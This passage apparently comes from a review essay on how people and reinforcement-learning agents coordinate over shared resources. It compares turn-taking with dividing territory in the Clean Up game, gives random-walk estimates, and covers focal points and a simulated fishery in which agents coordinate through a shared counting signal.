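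The measure could also miss a mixture of the two arrangements. It pools all the visits in an episode, so players who worked at opposite ends of the river and later swapped ends would appear to overlap completely. The boats at Alanya would get the lowest possible score over a full cycle, even though each is alone at its spot for a day before moving on.

### Whether turns brought in more apples

Groups with higher turn-taking scores also earned more. A 0.1 increase in the score was associated with about 378 more points per episode among people and about 103 more among agents. Hughes and colleagues think that groups settled on turns because turns are easier to learn than territories. The size of the benefit also matters, because if taking turns brought in no extra apples, it would be little more than a by-product of the reputation reward.

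They used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the benefit of being identifiable came through turn-taking. The method first measures the total effect of being identifiable on points, then the effect that remains between groups with the same turn-taking score. It attributes the difference to turn-taking.

| | Total effect on points | Effect through turn-taking | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
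| People | 244.9 | 70.9 | 174.0 |
| Agents | 264.8 | 123.6 | 141.2 |

On these figures, turn-taking accounts for 29 per cent of the gain among people and 47 per cent among agents. Even if the analysis attributes the right share to turn-taking, most of the human gain therefore came from something else.

Whether turn-taking increased the harvest is uncertain, because Hughes and colleagues varied whether players were identifiable but not whether they took turns. Anything else that raises both the turn-taking score and the harvest will look like an effect of turn-taking. For example, if three players who had stayed in the orchard start helping to clean, the river gets cleaner and the score rises, regardless of the order in which the five players clean.

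A second measure of timing avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on who does the cleaning. Hughes and colleagues split each episode into ten periods and calculated how evenly the group's cleaning was spread across them. The score is 1 for a group that cleans equally in all ten periods, and 0.5 for a group that does all its cleaning at an even rate in the first five. People averaged 0.85 when identifiable and 0.84 when anonymous, and agents averaged 0.87 and 0.84 in the same conditions. These differences are small but statistically significant. Steadier groups also earned more, and among people, a score 0.01 higher was associated with about 96 more points.

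This fits how the orchard works, since apples stop growing whenever pollution passes the threshold, and a later burst of cleaning can't restore the lost growth. Taking turns is one way to keep somebody at the river. A single player who never left it would clean just as steadily, but the turn-taking score would be 0 and that player would get few apples.

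## Why turn-taking may be easier to learn than territory

Hughes and colleagues suggest that players in Clean Up took turns because taking turns is easier to learn than dividing territory. They argue that a player can easily notice when the river needs a new cleaner, while agents that move at random almost never keep to separate areas.

They developed this explanation after they had the results. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, had attributed the same turn-taking to the reward for reputation and made no argument about what is easy to learn. Neither study varied how easy turn-taking or territory was to learn.

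### What happens when a cleaner leaves

Suppose A is cleaning the river while B, C, D and E pick apples.

1. A leaves the river and walks back to the orchard.
2. Nobody is cleaning, so pollution builds up.
3. Apples grow back more slowly and eventually stop.
4. B finds fewer apples, and its reward falls.

If B sometimes happens to walk to the river soon after A leaves, the apples keep growing and B can collect more of them later. Over many episodes, B can learn to treat A leaving as a cue to go and clean the river.

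The delay between the cue and its effect is fairly short. On each step, a new unit of pollution appears with probability 0.5 in the agents' version of the game and 0.6 in the people's. Suppose the river has room for 100 units and A leaves it completely clean. In the agents' version, apple growth would fall by half after about 32 steps and stop after 64. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple lost 64 steps from now counts 53 per cent as much as one lost immediately. In the people's version, growth would start to slow about three seconds after A left and stop after six.

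The cue is not always reliable. If two players are cleaning and one leaves, the river may stay clean. Agents also can't learn from the cue until some of them already clean, because each training episode starts with the river too polluted for a departure to matter. Once B promptly replaces A every time, departures no longer lead to a shortage, but B still has a reason to keep replacing A because the shortage would return if it stopped.

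A departure also shows only that somebody should clean, not who should. All four players in the orchard may see A leave, and each would rather one of the others went. The reputation reward helps determine who goes, because it penalises the agents that have cleaned least in recent steps.

Agents in the anonymous condition could also see a cleaner leave, but they entered the river in an order no more regular than chance, so seeing a departure was not enough to produce a rotation. Agents seem to have also needed good information about who had cleaned, or the reward based on it.

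### How rarely a random walker stays in one place

The other half of the argument is about exploration. Hughes and colleagues point out that a random walk is unlikely to stay in a small area, and that five are even less likely to stay in five separate areas. They give no figures, but a simple model can provide some.

A walker starts at the centre of a box of L by L squares. On each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, with equal probability. Number the columns and rows from 1 to L, so that the walker leaves the box when its column or row reaches 0 or L + 1. Now imagine a large crowd of such walkers, spread out so that the number on the square in column x and row y is proportional to

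sin(πx/(L+1)) × sin(πy/(L+1))

The crowd is densest in the middle and thins out towards the edges. After one step, the number on each square is a quarter of the total that stood on its four neighbours. Since sin(a − b) + sin(a + b) = 2 sin a cos b, this comes to cos(π/(L+1)) times the number that stood on the square itself. The crowd keeps its shape and loses the same fraction of its members on every step. A single walker's chance of staying inside for T steps is therefore roughly proportional to

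cos(π/(L+1))^T

For a 5-by-5 box, the cosine is 0.866, so about 13 per cent of the remaining walkers leave on each step. A walker that starts at the centre is slightly more likely than average to still be inside, which multiplies the result by about 1.56.

| Steps | One walker stays in its box | Five walkers all stay in their own boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 1 in 150 |
| 20 | 9% | 1 in 190,000 |
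| 100 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 2 × 10³⁰ |

A rotation seems far easier to produce by accident. If each of the five players is equally likely to make each of ten entries to the river, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible orders. In 120 of them, all five players enter once and then enter again in the same order. The chance of a perfect rotation is therefore about 1 in 80,000.

However, the size of this gap depends heavily on the assumptions. Real agents sometimes pause or use tools instead of moving. If only half of a walker's random actions were moves, its chance of staying in the box for 100 steps would rise to about 1 in 660. For five walkers, the chance would be about 1 in 10¹⁴, roughly 10¹⁶ times higher than before.

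The comparison is also unfair because it counts single steps for territories but whole trips for turns. It assumes that players make ten trips to the river, which random walkers would not do reliably either.

Suppose instead that the river has five stretches, and that each of the five players makes two trips, choosing a stretch at random each time. There are again 5¹⁰ possible outcomes. In 120 of them, every player returns to the same stretch and no two players share one. The chance of a perfect division is therefore about 1 in 80,000, the same as for a perfect rotation.

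Territories in Clean Up are better defined by trips to the river than by long stays there. A player who never left its part of the river would get no apples, so a territory only requires each player to return to the same stretch whenever it cleans.

### Whether small steps pay

Agents adjust their behaviour after each partial success, so the chance of a complete pattern appearing by accident does not measure how easily they can learn it. An arrangement is easy to learn if small accidental steps towards it bring more reward than the agent was getting before. In the apple game, agents learned to exclude rivals because a single well-timed shot could leave them with more apples.

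In Clean Up, B takes a small step towards turn-taking when it goes to the river soon after A leaves. This can benefit B whatever C, D and E do, even without ten entries in perfect order, because it keeps the apples growing and reduces B's penalty for cleaning less than average.

B could take a small step towards territories by cleaning a stretch that A is neglecting. B would find more pollution there and could remove it faster, so players at the river together have some reason to spread out. But B has little reason to return to the same stretch next time, since any dirty stretch will do. Keeping to one stretch helps B only if the others also keep to theirs, for example if B can rely on A to look after the top half and doesn't have to check it.

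This argument supports Hughes and colleagues' conclusion better than the random walk argument does, but nobody has measured these small gains in Clean Up.

Taking turns may also have suited the task of cleaning the river. An average of about 0.2 people or 0.42 agents were cleaning at each step, judging by the total cleaning in identifiable groups and the length of the episodes. These figures leave out time spent walking and aiming, but they suggest that players seldom cleaned at the same time and so had little need to divide the river.

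Territories require more walking than turn-taking, because every player has to travel to the river. Suppose a round trip from the orchard takes 20 steps and the river regularly needs 40 steps of cleaning. One player cleaning it alone spends 60 steps away from the apples. If five players clean equal stretches, each spends 20 steps walking and 8 cleaning, for a total of 140 steps. Players would then earn more by taking turns, and might learn to do so even if territories were just as easy to discover.

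### Focal points with and without thinking

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a *focal point* to explain how people coordinate when they can't talk and several equilibria are equally good. They choose one that stands out. Suppose two people must each search half of a square grid without overlapping. They could split it in a huge number of ways, but most people would probably think of left and right or top and bottom. Payoffs can't explain this preference, because every even split has the same payoff.

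*Self-organized division of cognitive labor* (Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone, 2021) describes two ways to understand focal points. A player may reason that the other player will expect the obvious choice, will expect the first player to expect it, and so on. Or the obvious choice may attract attention without any such reasoning.

Hughes and colleagues define a focal point, for a given population of learners, as the equilibrium that is easiest for those learners to learn. This definition does not require players to see the alternatives. The focal point might be the equilibrium that agents find first through trial and error. Hughes and colleagues compare it to a default option, which people often settle on because it is already there.

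In this version, the focal point depends on how the players learn. Agents without memory, for instance, would have trouble timing their turns, so the same game might have a different focal point for them. Ease of learning also depends partly on payoffs, since agents learn faster when early steps are well rewarded. Schelling's focal points, by contrast, are meant to explain choices that the payoffs leave open.

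With this definition, researchers can measure how easy something is to learn. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence that turns are easy to learn is that the agents learned them. To avoid this, researchers could reward some agents directly for turns and others for territories, then compare how long each group takes to learn. They could also train many separate populations in the ordinary game and count how many end up with each arrangement.

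The existing experiment can't provide such a count, because Hughes and colleagues drew all 24 groups in each condition from a single population, whose members had learned by playing with one another. As evidence about which convention emerges, the 24 groups are closer to one observation than to 24 independent ones.

### People who learned to divide a space

People can learn to divide a space without talking, even when they would be very unlikely to do so by chance. Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone paired 90 students and had each pair play 60 rounds on a grid of 64 tiles. In half of the rounds, on average, the computer hid a unicorn under one tile. Both players uncovered tiles at the same time and then said whether there was a unicorn. Each player gained 32 points for a correct answer, lost 64 for a wrong one, and lost one point for every tile that both had uncovered. Players could see their partner's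 answer, but not which tiles their partner had uncovered, except for those they had uncovered too.

If each player had picked 32 tiles at random, the two would have covered the grid without overlapping about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁸ rounds. Yet 26 of the 45 pairs learned to split it. Most divided it into left and right, top and bottom, or inside and outside halves, or had one player search everything while the other searched nothing. No player searched one of these halves in the first round. The successful pairs took at least 11 rounds to settle on a split, and most settled around the 20th.

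Players coordinated partly by repeating what had worked. After a high score, they chose nearly the same tiles again 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent after a low score. Players could also tell where their partner was searching when their tiles overlapped. Pairs whose searches overlapped a lot did best when one player stuck to a region and the other adapted.

Simulations helped explain why a split was easier to find than the odds suggest. The simulated players usually chose one of eight obvious regions, each with a 10 per cent chance, rather than single tiles. Two players therefore chose complementary regions by luck in about 8 per cent of rounds. Players that also tended to repeat a region that had scored well learned to divide the grid, while those without that tendency did not improve.

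In other experiments, people divided the space much more quickly. *Labor division in collaborative visual search*, a review of studies in which two people look for something on a screen, reports that pairs generally try to divide the screen, usually within a few trials and most often into left and right.

Players can have useful signals about space as well as time. *Assessing Team Effectiveness by How Players Structure Their Search* (Nalepka, Prants and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which teams of three searched a large virtual desert for moving targets and herded them into a central area. The researchers varied how far players could see and whether a display showed where their teammates were. They expected teams with better information to divide the search more effectively and search less ground twice.

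These tasks favour dividing space more than Clean Up does, because the partners usually have the same goal, they search at the same time, and any overlap wastes effort. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people are generally unlikely to discover territories.

### Agents that divided the river

Learning agents have divided the river in Clean Up itself. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, trained teams with PPO and split every apple's reward equally among the team's members. In a team of four, two agents specialised in cleaning and two in picking apples. One cleaner worked in the top half of the river and the other in the bottom half. This shows that agents can find territories without any help with exploration, though it is unclear how many of the ten training runs produced this pattern.

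The shared reward made this easier in two ways. An agent at the river earned a quarter of a point whenever a teammate ate an apple, so it could learn the value of cleaning without first returning to the orchard. It also had no reason to take a turn at picking, because cleaners earned as much as pickers. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that only cleaned would have got no apples.

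Sharing worked less well in larger teams. When Radke and colleagues trained a team of six, three agents became cleaners, but two of them worked on much the same part of the river. The researchers explain that each agent's actions have less effect on the average reward as the team grows. A cleaner that moves to a neglected stretch may therefore improve the harvest without receiving a clear enough signal that its move helped.

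McKee and colleagues also note that agents in earlier studies of Clean Up divided territory in some cases and took turns in others, depending on the extra reward that researchers gave them. The reward must affect which solution agents learn, so random exploration cannot be the whole explanation.

### Whether people learned to take turns by playing

The explanation is even harder to apply to the people. If they had learned when to clean by watching others leave, their groups should have earned more with practice, but returns did not change significantly in any of the four comparisons that Hughes and colleagues made (p-values from 0.21 to 0.75).

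People may still have learned something. Each comparison covered only 12 groups, too few to reveal a small improvement, and players could have learned a lot within the first episode. They also seem to have changed how they coordinated, because turn-taking and territoriality scores both differed significantly between the first seven episodes and the last seven.

But the tutorials had already taught people that pollution builds up and slows the growth of apples, so they did not need to discover the link between cleaning and apples from departures. Many probably also arrived with the idea that people should take turns at a chore. If so, turn-taking was a focal point in a sense closer to Schelling's, because players expected one another to find it natural.

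Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people do not start by moving at random. They suggest that people have learned from video games to explore the whole map, which would make them unlikely to divide it into territories by chance. They did not report how much experience the participants had with video games, or whether more experienced players explored more of the map. Someone who first explores the whole river can still settle in one part of it later.

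Two recent experiments suggest that people learn slowly about a shared resource when others are harvesting it too. In *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource (2026)*, 351 people played three games in a row, each with three computer partners that cooperated if the participant did. Most people did better by the third game, but only about 9 per cent found a sustainable strategy that yielded more than taking as much as possible early on. Unlike in Clean Up, the partners were always willing to cooperate, so selfish partners can't explain the failures.

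*Social dynamics interfere with learning how to manage resources (2026)* tested more directly how partners affect learning. Its 320 participants managed a resource alone, some after practising alone, some after sharing a resource with three computer partners, and some with no experience. The computer partners harvested sustainably, harvested unsustainably or adapted to what others did. People who had practised alone did best. People whose partners had consistently harvested sustainably or unsustainably also did better than people with no experience, but people whose partners had adapted did not.

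This may be because partners who react make it harder to tell how the resource would have changed without their reactions. Players in Clean Up face the same difficulty. If somebody always takes over when A leaves, B never finds out what would have happened to the apples otherwise. But both experiments were about limiting a harvest, and people may find it easier to learn when a river needs cleaning.

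### How exploration affects the outcome

Theoretical work supports the more general idea that exploration can determine which equilibrium learners reach. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning (2020)* proves that, in a smooth version of Q-learning, even a tiny change in the amount of exploration can change how many equilibria there are and which are stable. Adjusting exploration can therefore move learners to a different equilibrium, which may be much better or much worse.

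Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a type of learning closely related to the one used in Clean Up, with an entropy bonus that keeps agents exploring. In one of their games, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 5. If either player defects, the environment deteriorates and neither can earn anything until it recovers, which takes 20 steps on average.

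With an entropy bonus weighted at 0.5, about half of all starting behaviours led to cooperation and the rest to defection. With a weight of 1.5, every starting behaviour led to cooperation, because the extra exploration stopped players from getting stuck in defection. Much higher weights undermined cooperation because players acted too randomly to keep it up.

The agents in Clean Up had a much smaller entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.00154. In the model by Geng and colleagues, once learning settles, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is

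exp(difference in value / weight of the bonus)

With the weight used in Clean Up, an action worth just 0.01 points more than another would be about 660 times as likely to be chosen. The bonus would preserve very little exploration once agents had learned even slight differences between actions. If the same holds in Clean Up, what the agents did early in training could have had a large effect on the behavior they settled on. This is a guess, because agents in the model see the whole state of the game and judge the value of each action accurately, while agents in Clean Up see only part of the map.

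In *Competitive exploration in structured environments (2026)*, each agent slightly raises or lowers its exploration rate after each game if this would increase its payoff. Here too, when more than one outcome is stable, the one the agents reach depends partly on their starting rates.

Learners may still abandon the arrangement they find first. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games (2025)* examines which states a group of learners is in most often when exploration becomes very rare. In this model too, the players' exploration determines the long-run outcome. But over a long enough period, an arrangement's stability can matter more than how soon learners discover it.

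Suppose accidents break up a rotation once in 100 episodes and a set of territories once in 10,000, and that agents switch to the other arrangement each time. They would spend about 99 per cent of their time with territories, even if they had discovered the rotation first. Nobody has measured how often either arrangement breaks down in Clean Up, so turns may have lasted there because they were hard to disrupt rather than easy to find.

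A larger entropy bonus would not necessarily help agents find new arrangements, because the bonus adds randomness to one action at a time. Geng and colleagues note that it may even disrupt the coordinated sequences of actions that successful behaviour requires.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers could test the departure cue by training agents in a version of Clean Up where players in the orchard cannot see the river, and comparing them with agents that have an equally large but unimportant area hidden. If agents learn to take turns by watching cleaners leave, hiding the river should lower their turn-taking scores towards those from shuffled entries.

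The figures on recent cleaning complicate this test because agents can also use them to tell when someone has stopped. Researchers would need to run it both with and without the figures. If agents kept rotating with the river hidden but the figures available, seeing someone leave would not be essential. Researchers could also keep the river visible but have pollution arrive in unpredictable bursts, which would make departures a less reliable warning without changing the average workload.

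Researchers could test whether territories are hard to discover or hard to keep by starting the agents off with them. For the first part of training, invisible walls would confine each agent to its own fifth of the river but leave the orchard open to all. The same five agents would have to train together throughout, since agents that constantly change partners can't easily agree on who gets which stretch.

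The researchers would then remove the walls. If the agents stayed in their own stretches, this would support the idea that the original agents never discovered a workable alternative. If they went back to taking turns, the rarity of territories in random exploration could not be the main reason for turn-taking, because these agents had plenty of experience with territories. Other groups could start with an enforced rotation, to check whether agents keep whatever arrangement they begin with.

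Changing how agents explore could also test the random-walk argument. Some agents could explore one random action at a time, as they do now, while others occasionally pick a random part of the river and clean there for 50 steps. If territories are rare because random walkers drift, the second group should develop them more often. Changing only the weight of the entropy bonus would be a weaker test, because it makes agents wander more or less without making them try out places.

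Each version would need many separately trained populations, because researchers couldn't tell from one whether turn-taking is nearly inevitable or just one of two common outcomes. If 20 populations were trained and all of them learned to take turns, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that at least 86 per cent of such populations would do so.

Another useful test would be to increase the pollution until several players had to clean at once. If agents took turns mainly because one cleaner was usually enough, they should then start dividing the river.

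Researchers could hide the river from human participants in the same way and skip the tutorial on how pollution affects apples. They could also ask participants beforehand how often they play video games and how they expect a group to share the cleaning. If most people already expected to take turns, and did so from the first minute even without seeing anyone leave, learning during the game could not explain the turn-taking.

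## A shared clock in a simulated fishery

In Clean Up, seeing a cleaner leave the river can help an agent anticipate a shortage of apples. A cue unrelated to the resource can also help. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained groups of up to 64 agents to fish a single stock. All the agents in a group could see a number that rose by one each season and restarted after reaching a limit. The number did not depend on the fish or on what any agent did, yet agents that saw it often kept the stock alive in settings where agents without it wiped it out.

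The fishery has no map, so the agents could not divide territory. The experiment can show what helps agents take turns, but not whether they would prefer taking turns to dividing territory.

### How the stock changes

Each season, every agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Let E be the total effort, s the stock at the start of the season, and S the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes. The group's catch is

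H = E × s/(2S)

unless this is more than s, in which case the agents catch every fish. The factor s/(2S) is the *catchability*, or the catch per unit of effort, which is higher when fish are plentiful. Agents share the catch in proportion to their effort, and fishing costs them nothing.

The fish left over, x = s − H, then grow to

F(x) = x × exp(r(1 − x/S))

where r is the growth rate, set to 1 in most of the experiments. At x = S the exponent is zero and the stock stays the same. A stock at half of S grows to 82 per cent of S, and a very small one grows almost 2.7-fold.

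Suppose four agents share a stock with S = 2.215. If they all fish at full effort, they catch 4/4.43, or 90.3 per cent, of the fish. The remaining 9.7 per cent grows to 0.097 × exp(0.903), or 23.9 per cent of S. If they instead fish in pairs, with one pair resting each season, the active pair catches 45.2 per cent of the fish each season. The table gives stocks and catches as percentages of S.

| Season | Stock, all four fish | Catch, all four fish | Stock, pairs alternate | Catch, pairs alternate |
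|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90.3 | 100 | 45.2 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 21.6 | 86.1 | 38.9 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 80.1 | 36.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | | 77.0 | |

The alternating pairs have caught slightly more after only three seasons, and they still have most of their fish.

However, all four agents could get exactly the same result by fishing every season at half effort, because the stock depends only on total effort. Boats in this model never get in one another's way, unlike the two fishers who split the yield when they chose the same spot. The agents have to limit their total effort, and taking turns is one way to do that.

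How much the agents have to hold back depends on how scarce the fish are. With r = 1, the stock can grow at most 2.7-fold in a season, so it dies out if the agents keep leaving less than 37 per cent of it. Danassis and colleagues describe scarcity with a multiplier, M. If all the agents fish at full effort, they leave exactly 37 per cent of the stock at M = 1 and catch every fish in the first season at M = 0.63 or below. The example above has M = 0.7.

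### Fishing at the same time by accident

Apart from the number, each agent saw only its own effort and catch in the previous season. Suppose two such agents both follow the rule "fish if I rested last season, and rest if I fished". They will alternate forever if one starts by fishing and the other by resting, but if both start the same way, they will always fish and rest together. An agent might infer from a poor catch that something is wrong, but not which of them should change.

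Acting at random does not solve the problem. If each of four agents fishes with probability one half, exactly two fish in only 3 seasons out of 8 on average, and three or four fish in 5 out of 16. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case in *Position*, in which agents choose among as many lanes as there are agents. If they choose independently and at random, an agent collides with at least one other 50 per cent of the time in a group of two, 58 per cent in a group of four, and about 63 per cent in a very large group.

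If all four agents see the same number, two can fish when it is odd and the other two when it is even. They coordinate without sending messages, and each still follows its own policy. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves that one shared signal with two values is enough for two separate policies to reproduce exactly a pattern in which a fair coin decides which agent acts and which does not. Without a shared signal, two agents that each act half the time will sometimes both act.

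The number alone does not determine who fishes when. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that shared randomness cannot by itself distinguish users, because they all see the same value. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) notes that agents with the same policy and the same observations must behave alike unless they differ internally. In the fishery, each agent learned its own policy, so chance events early in learning could lead one agent to fish on odd numbers and another on even ones.

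### Traffic lights and correlated equilibrium

In a *correlated equilibrium*, players coordinate using signals. Each player has a rule for responding to the signal it sees, and nobody gains by responding differently while the others follow their rules. Danassis and colleagues give traffic lights as the most prominent example. Red means stop only by convention, but a driver facing a red light has good reason to stop because the drivers on the other road have a green light and will be crossing.

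*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) also describes a weaker version, *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by ignoring the signal altogether, but a player might gain by disobeying particular recommendations.

Private signals can achieve more than public ones. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a game of chicken between two drivers. Each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. In the equilibrium where each driver randomizes independently, their expected total is 9.33. A mediator can raise this to 10.5 by telling both drivers to swerve half the time and only one, chosen at random with equal probability, the other half. Each driver hears only their own instruction, so a driver told to swerve can't be sure that the other will too.

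A public clock could not achieve this. If both drivers knew that the clock meant "both swerve", each would go straight to get 7 instead of 6. They could use the clock to alternate who swerves, but their total would be only 9. But in the earlier game with two fishing spots, a public clock would raise the total from 10.29 to 14, because collisions there waste so much.

The comparison with traffic lights is weaker for the simulated fishery, because fishing out of turn does not cause a crash. In the example with alternating pairs, once the stock has settled, an agent that fishes out of turn once gains about 0.36 units of fish and, if the others keep to the schedule, loses only about 0.20 over the following seasons because the stock is lower. But an agent that fished every season would end up with about 13 per cent less fish than one that kept to the schedule. Danassis and colleagues did not report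 whether any trained agent could gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs, so their results do not show that the agents reached an equilibrium.

### More fish with a common number

Danassis and colleagues trained groups of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 agents at eleven levels of scarcity, from M = 0.2 to M = 1.2, with eight runs of each setting. The agents learned separately with PPO for up to 5,000 episodes, each of which ended after 500 seasons or when the fish ran out. In the main comparison, the number could take as many values as there were agents, while the control group saw a constant.

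The table shows the lowest M at which the stock lasted at least 450 seasons on average.

| Agents | Constant | Changing number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The number widened the range of sustainable conditions by an average of 46 per cent, by the researchers' own measure. It shortened training by an average of 13 per cent at M = 1 and below, where fish were scarcer, but lengthened it by 14 per cent where fish were more plentiful.

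In the 44 settings with eight or more agents, the number raised the total catch by 258 per cent on average, but four of those settings account for three quarters of that average. The median gain was about 19 per cent. The largest gain, 3,306 per cent, was for eight agents at M = 0.4, where the stock lasted 491 seasons instead of 11.

In another of the four, with 64 agents at M = 1, a little restraint was enough to raise the total catch from 297 to 5,351. Practically all of the agents fished at close to full effort without the number, and about 57 still did when they had it. On average, only one was close to resting. According to the equations, cutting total effort from 100 to 90 per cent would yield about 5,300 over an episode, so this gain did not require the agents to take turns.

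The number did not always help. Pairs of agents caught 9 per cent less with it at M = 0.5 and 5 per cent less at M = 0.6. When Danassis and colleagues used a different learning method, DDPG, they found no sustainable policies with or without the number.

The control group also doesn't show why the number helped. Its agents saw a constant, so they had no changing signal, either shared or private. An agent with a private clock could learn to fish on only some of its numbers, and this might reduce total effort enough to save the stock even if the agents' clocks didn't match. Researchers could test this by starting each agent's count at a different random point in every episode. If the catch stayed just as high, the agents would not have needed a common signal.

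### Turns, uneven effort and fallow periods

Danassis and colleagues show one run in which four agents clearly alternated at M = 0.5. Agents 1 and 3 fished when the number was 1 or 3, while agents 2 and 4 fished when it was 2 or 4. Without the number, all four fished every season at about 40 per cent effort. Across the eight runs of this setting, the average catch was 187 with the number and 179 without it, not a significant difference. Having every agent hold back equally worked about as well as taking turns, as the equations would suggest.

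To look for turn-taking in larger groups, the researchers counted how many agents were idle (effort below 0.33), moderate or active (0.66 and above) in an average season. Their summary compares groups at the scarcest level each group's stock survived, so groups with the number often faced a smaller stock. The figures below compare groups of eight agents at the same level, M = 0.5.

| | Idle | Moderate | Active |
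|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.4 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Changing number | 3.7 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The agents must have swapped between fishing and resting, although these figures alone don't show it. Their catches were nearly equal, with a Gini coefficient of only 0.05. If four agents had shared the catch equally while the other four got nothing, the coefficient would have been 0.5. Danassis and colleagues contrast the agents' nearly equal catches with the inequality that can arise when agents defend territories.

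The number raised these eight agents' catch by 36 per cent. Groups of 16 at M = 0.6 also split into idle and active agents, but caught no more than groups without the number. Agents can therefore learn to take turns even when doing so brings no measurable benefit.

#### How long the count should be

Agents can use a count whose length does not match the size of their group. The researchers showed counts of different lengths to 32 agents at M = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and compared their catches with those of agents that saw a constant.

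| Values in the count | Average gain in catch |
|---|---|
| 16 | 263% |
| 23 | 255% |
| 32 | 341% |
| 41 | 416% |
| 48 | 474% |

Danassis and colleagues suggest that a longer count allows more ways to combine the agents' efforts, including *fallow periods*, in which most agents hardly fish and the stock recovers. In the one example they show, two agents at M = 0.5 saw a count of three. One fished on the first number, the other on the second, and both rested on the third.

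A fallow season is valuable in this case. One agent at full effort leaves 37 per cent of the fish, so if the two alternated at full effort, the stock would never fully recover. It would fall to 69 per cent of S after one season, 54 per cent after two, and less than 3 per cent after 100. If both rested every third season, the stock would climb from 54 to 85 per cent by the end of the first cycle, and later cycles would each begin at about 81 per cent. The agents could also have alternated at less than full effort.

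Danassis and colleagues prove that a single owner who knew the state of the stock and did not discount the future would do best by switching between full effort and none. The fallow pattern resembles this policy, although the agents followed the count instead of measuring the stock. The researchers did not report how often fallow periods appeared across their runs, so it is unclear how much these periods contributed to the gain from longer counts.

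### Meaningless signals and news about the resource

The agents could also infer something about the fish stock, although Danassis and colleagues describe it as hidden. An agent that divided its last catch by its effort would get s/(2S), which rises and falls with the stock. Every agent that had fished could have calculated the same figure, unless the group had caught every fish. Agents without the shared clock still often overfished. They may not have learned to use this information, and they could not have used it to work out whose turn it was.

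Information about a resource, such as a cleaner leaving the river in Clean Up, can show agents when somebody should act. Once they have learned a convention, agents can also use a count unrelated to the state of the resource to decide who should act. Such a count can't give a false alarm, but agents that rely on it alone will rest in a fallow season even if the stock is full, and fish on schedule even if the stock has collapsed. Fishermen at Alanya used the calendar in both ways, to assign the spots and to reverse the boats' direction when the fish turned back.

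Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction. Agents can learn fixed roles and need no further signal if the best assignment of agents to lanes never changes, but those roles go out of date if the best assignment depends on something that no agent can see. In their simulation, the right lanes for four agents changed every 25 steps, and a coordinator that knew the right lanes sent new assignments at regular intervals. Intervals of 25 steps or less let the agents respond to every change, while longer ones left them in the wrong lanes some of the time.

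Agents that share a forecast can also coordinate without talking. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies learners that choose their actions separately but use the same prediction of changing conditions, which implicitly coordinates their policies. The paper proves that certain learning rules bring the group close to a correlated equilibrium that takes the conditions into account.

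### Later work on sharing and taking turns

A shared signal can lead agents to behave identically instead of taking turns. In *Kant-Q* (2026), agents share a random seed while they explore, so they all try the same action at the same time and learn what happens when everyone does it. In one test, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons, and the fish left each month double, up to that limit. The agents learned to take 10 tons each from a full lake. This left 50 tons, which grew back to 100, and each agent caught 120 tons over twelve months.

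Equal shares are less useful when only one agent at a time can get the full prize, as in the game Papadopoulos and colleagues studied. Some of their agents could see who had won the last round. Two agents need only this information to take turns, since the last winner can let the other go next. But even these pairs alternated less than random players, scoring 0.32 on the main measure of alternation compared with 0.49.

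One reason, the researchers suggest, is that an agent that gives way is rewarded only when its own turn comes. Another is that the other agent may not yet have learned to give way in return. A third is that in larger groups, knowing who won last is not enough to tell whose turn is next. Memory still helped the groups of ten. They scored 10 per cent below random players on a measure of exclusive wins, compared with 92 per cent below for groups without memory.

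Alternation in this game improved early in training, then declined as the agents explored less. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that agents win occasionally while exploring but do not discover how to coordinate their actions, and then settle into habits that work for each of them but not for the group. It suggests that independent learners may need outside help to take turns. A count with one value per agent would be a simple form of help to test, since it would give agents a cue for whose turn it is even in large groups.

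*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes work in which agents trained with the same basic method, Q-learning, reached optimal coordination in another game, the *minority game*. In this game, an odd number of players choose between two options, and those in the smaller group win. This may be an easier problem, because the players only have to split into groups of the right size. They don't have to take turns, since the split is optimal even if the same players win every time.

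## Alternating or keeping fixed roles in repeated contests

Researchers have also studied turn-taking in repeated contests that involve no renewable resource or territory. The same few players repeatedly compete for one prize, or decide who does a chore that only one of them needs to do. They can take turns or keep fixed roles, with one player always getting the prize or always doing the chore.

A fixed role resembles a territory because each player does the same thing every time and does not have to track whose turn it is. But a fisher with a territory can leave fish to catch later, while these games have no stock to protect. Two fishers can also have equally good bays, whereas a fixed role usually leaves somebody worse off, so people may reject it for reasons that would not apply to territories. A learning program can keep a fixed role by repeating one action, which random exploration finds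 far more easily than a division of space. These games are therefore better evidence about fairness and memory than about how hard territories are to discover.

### One good prize and two players

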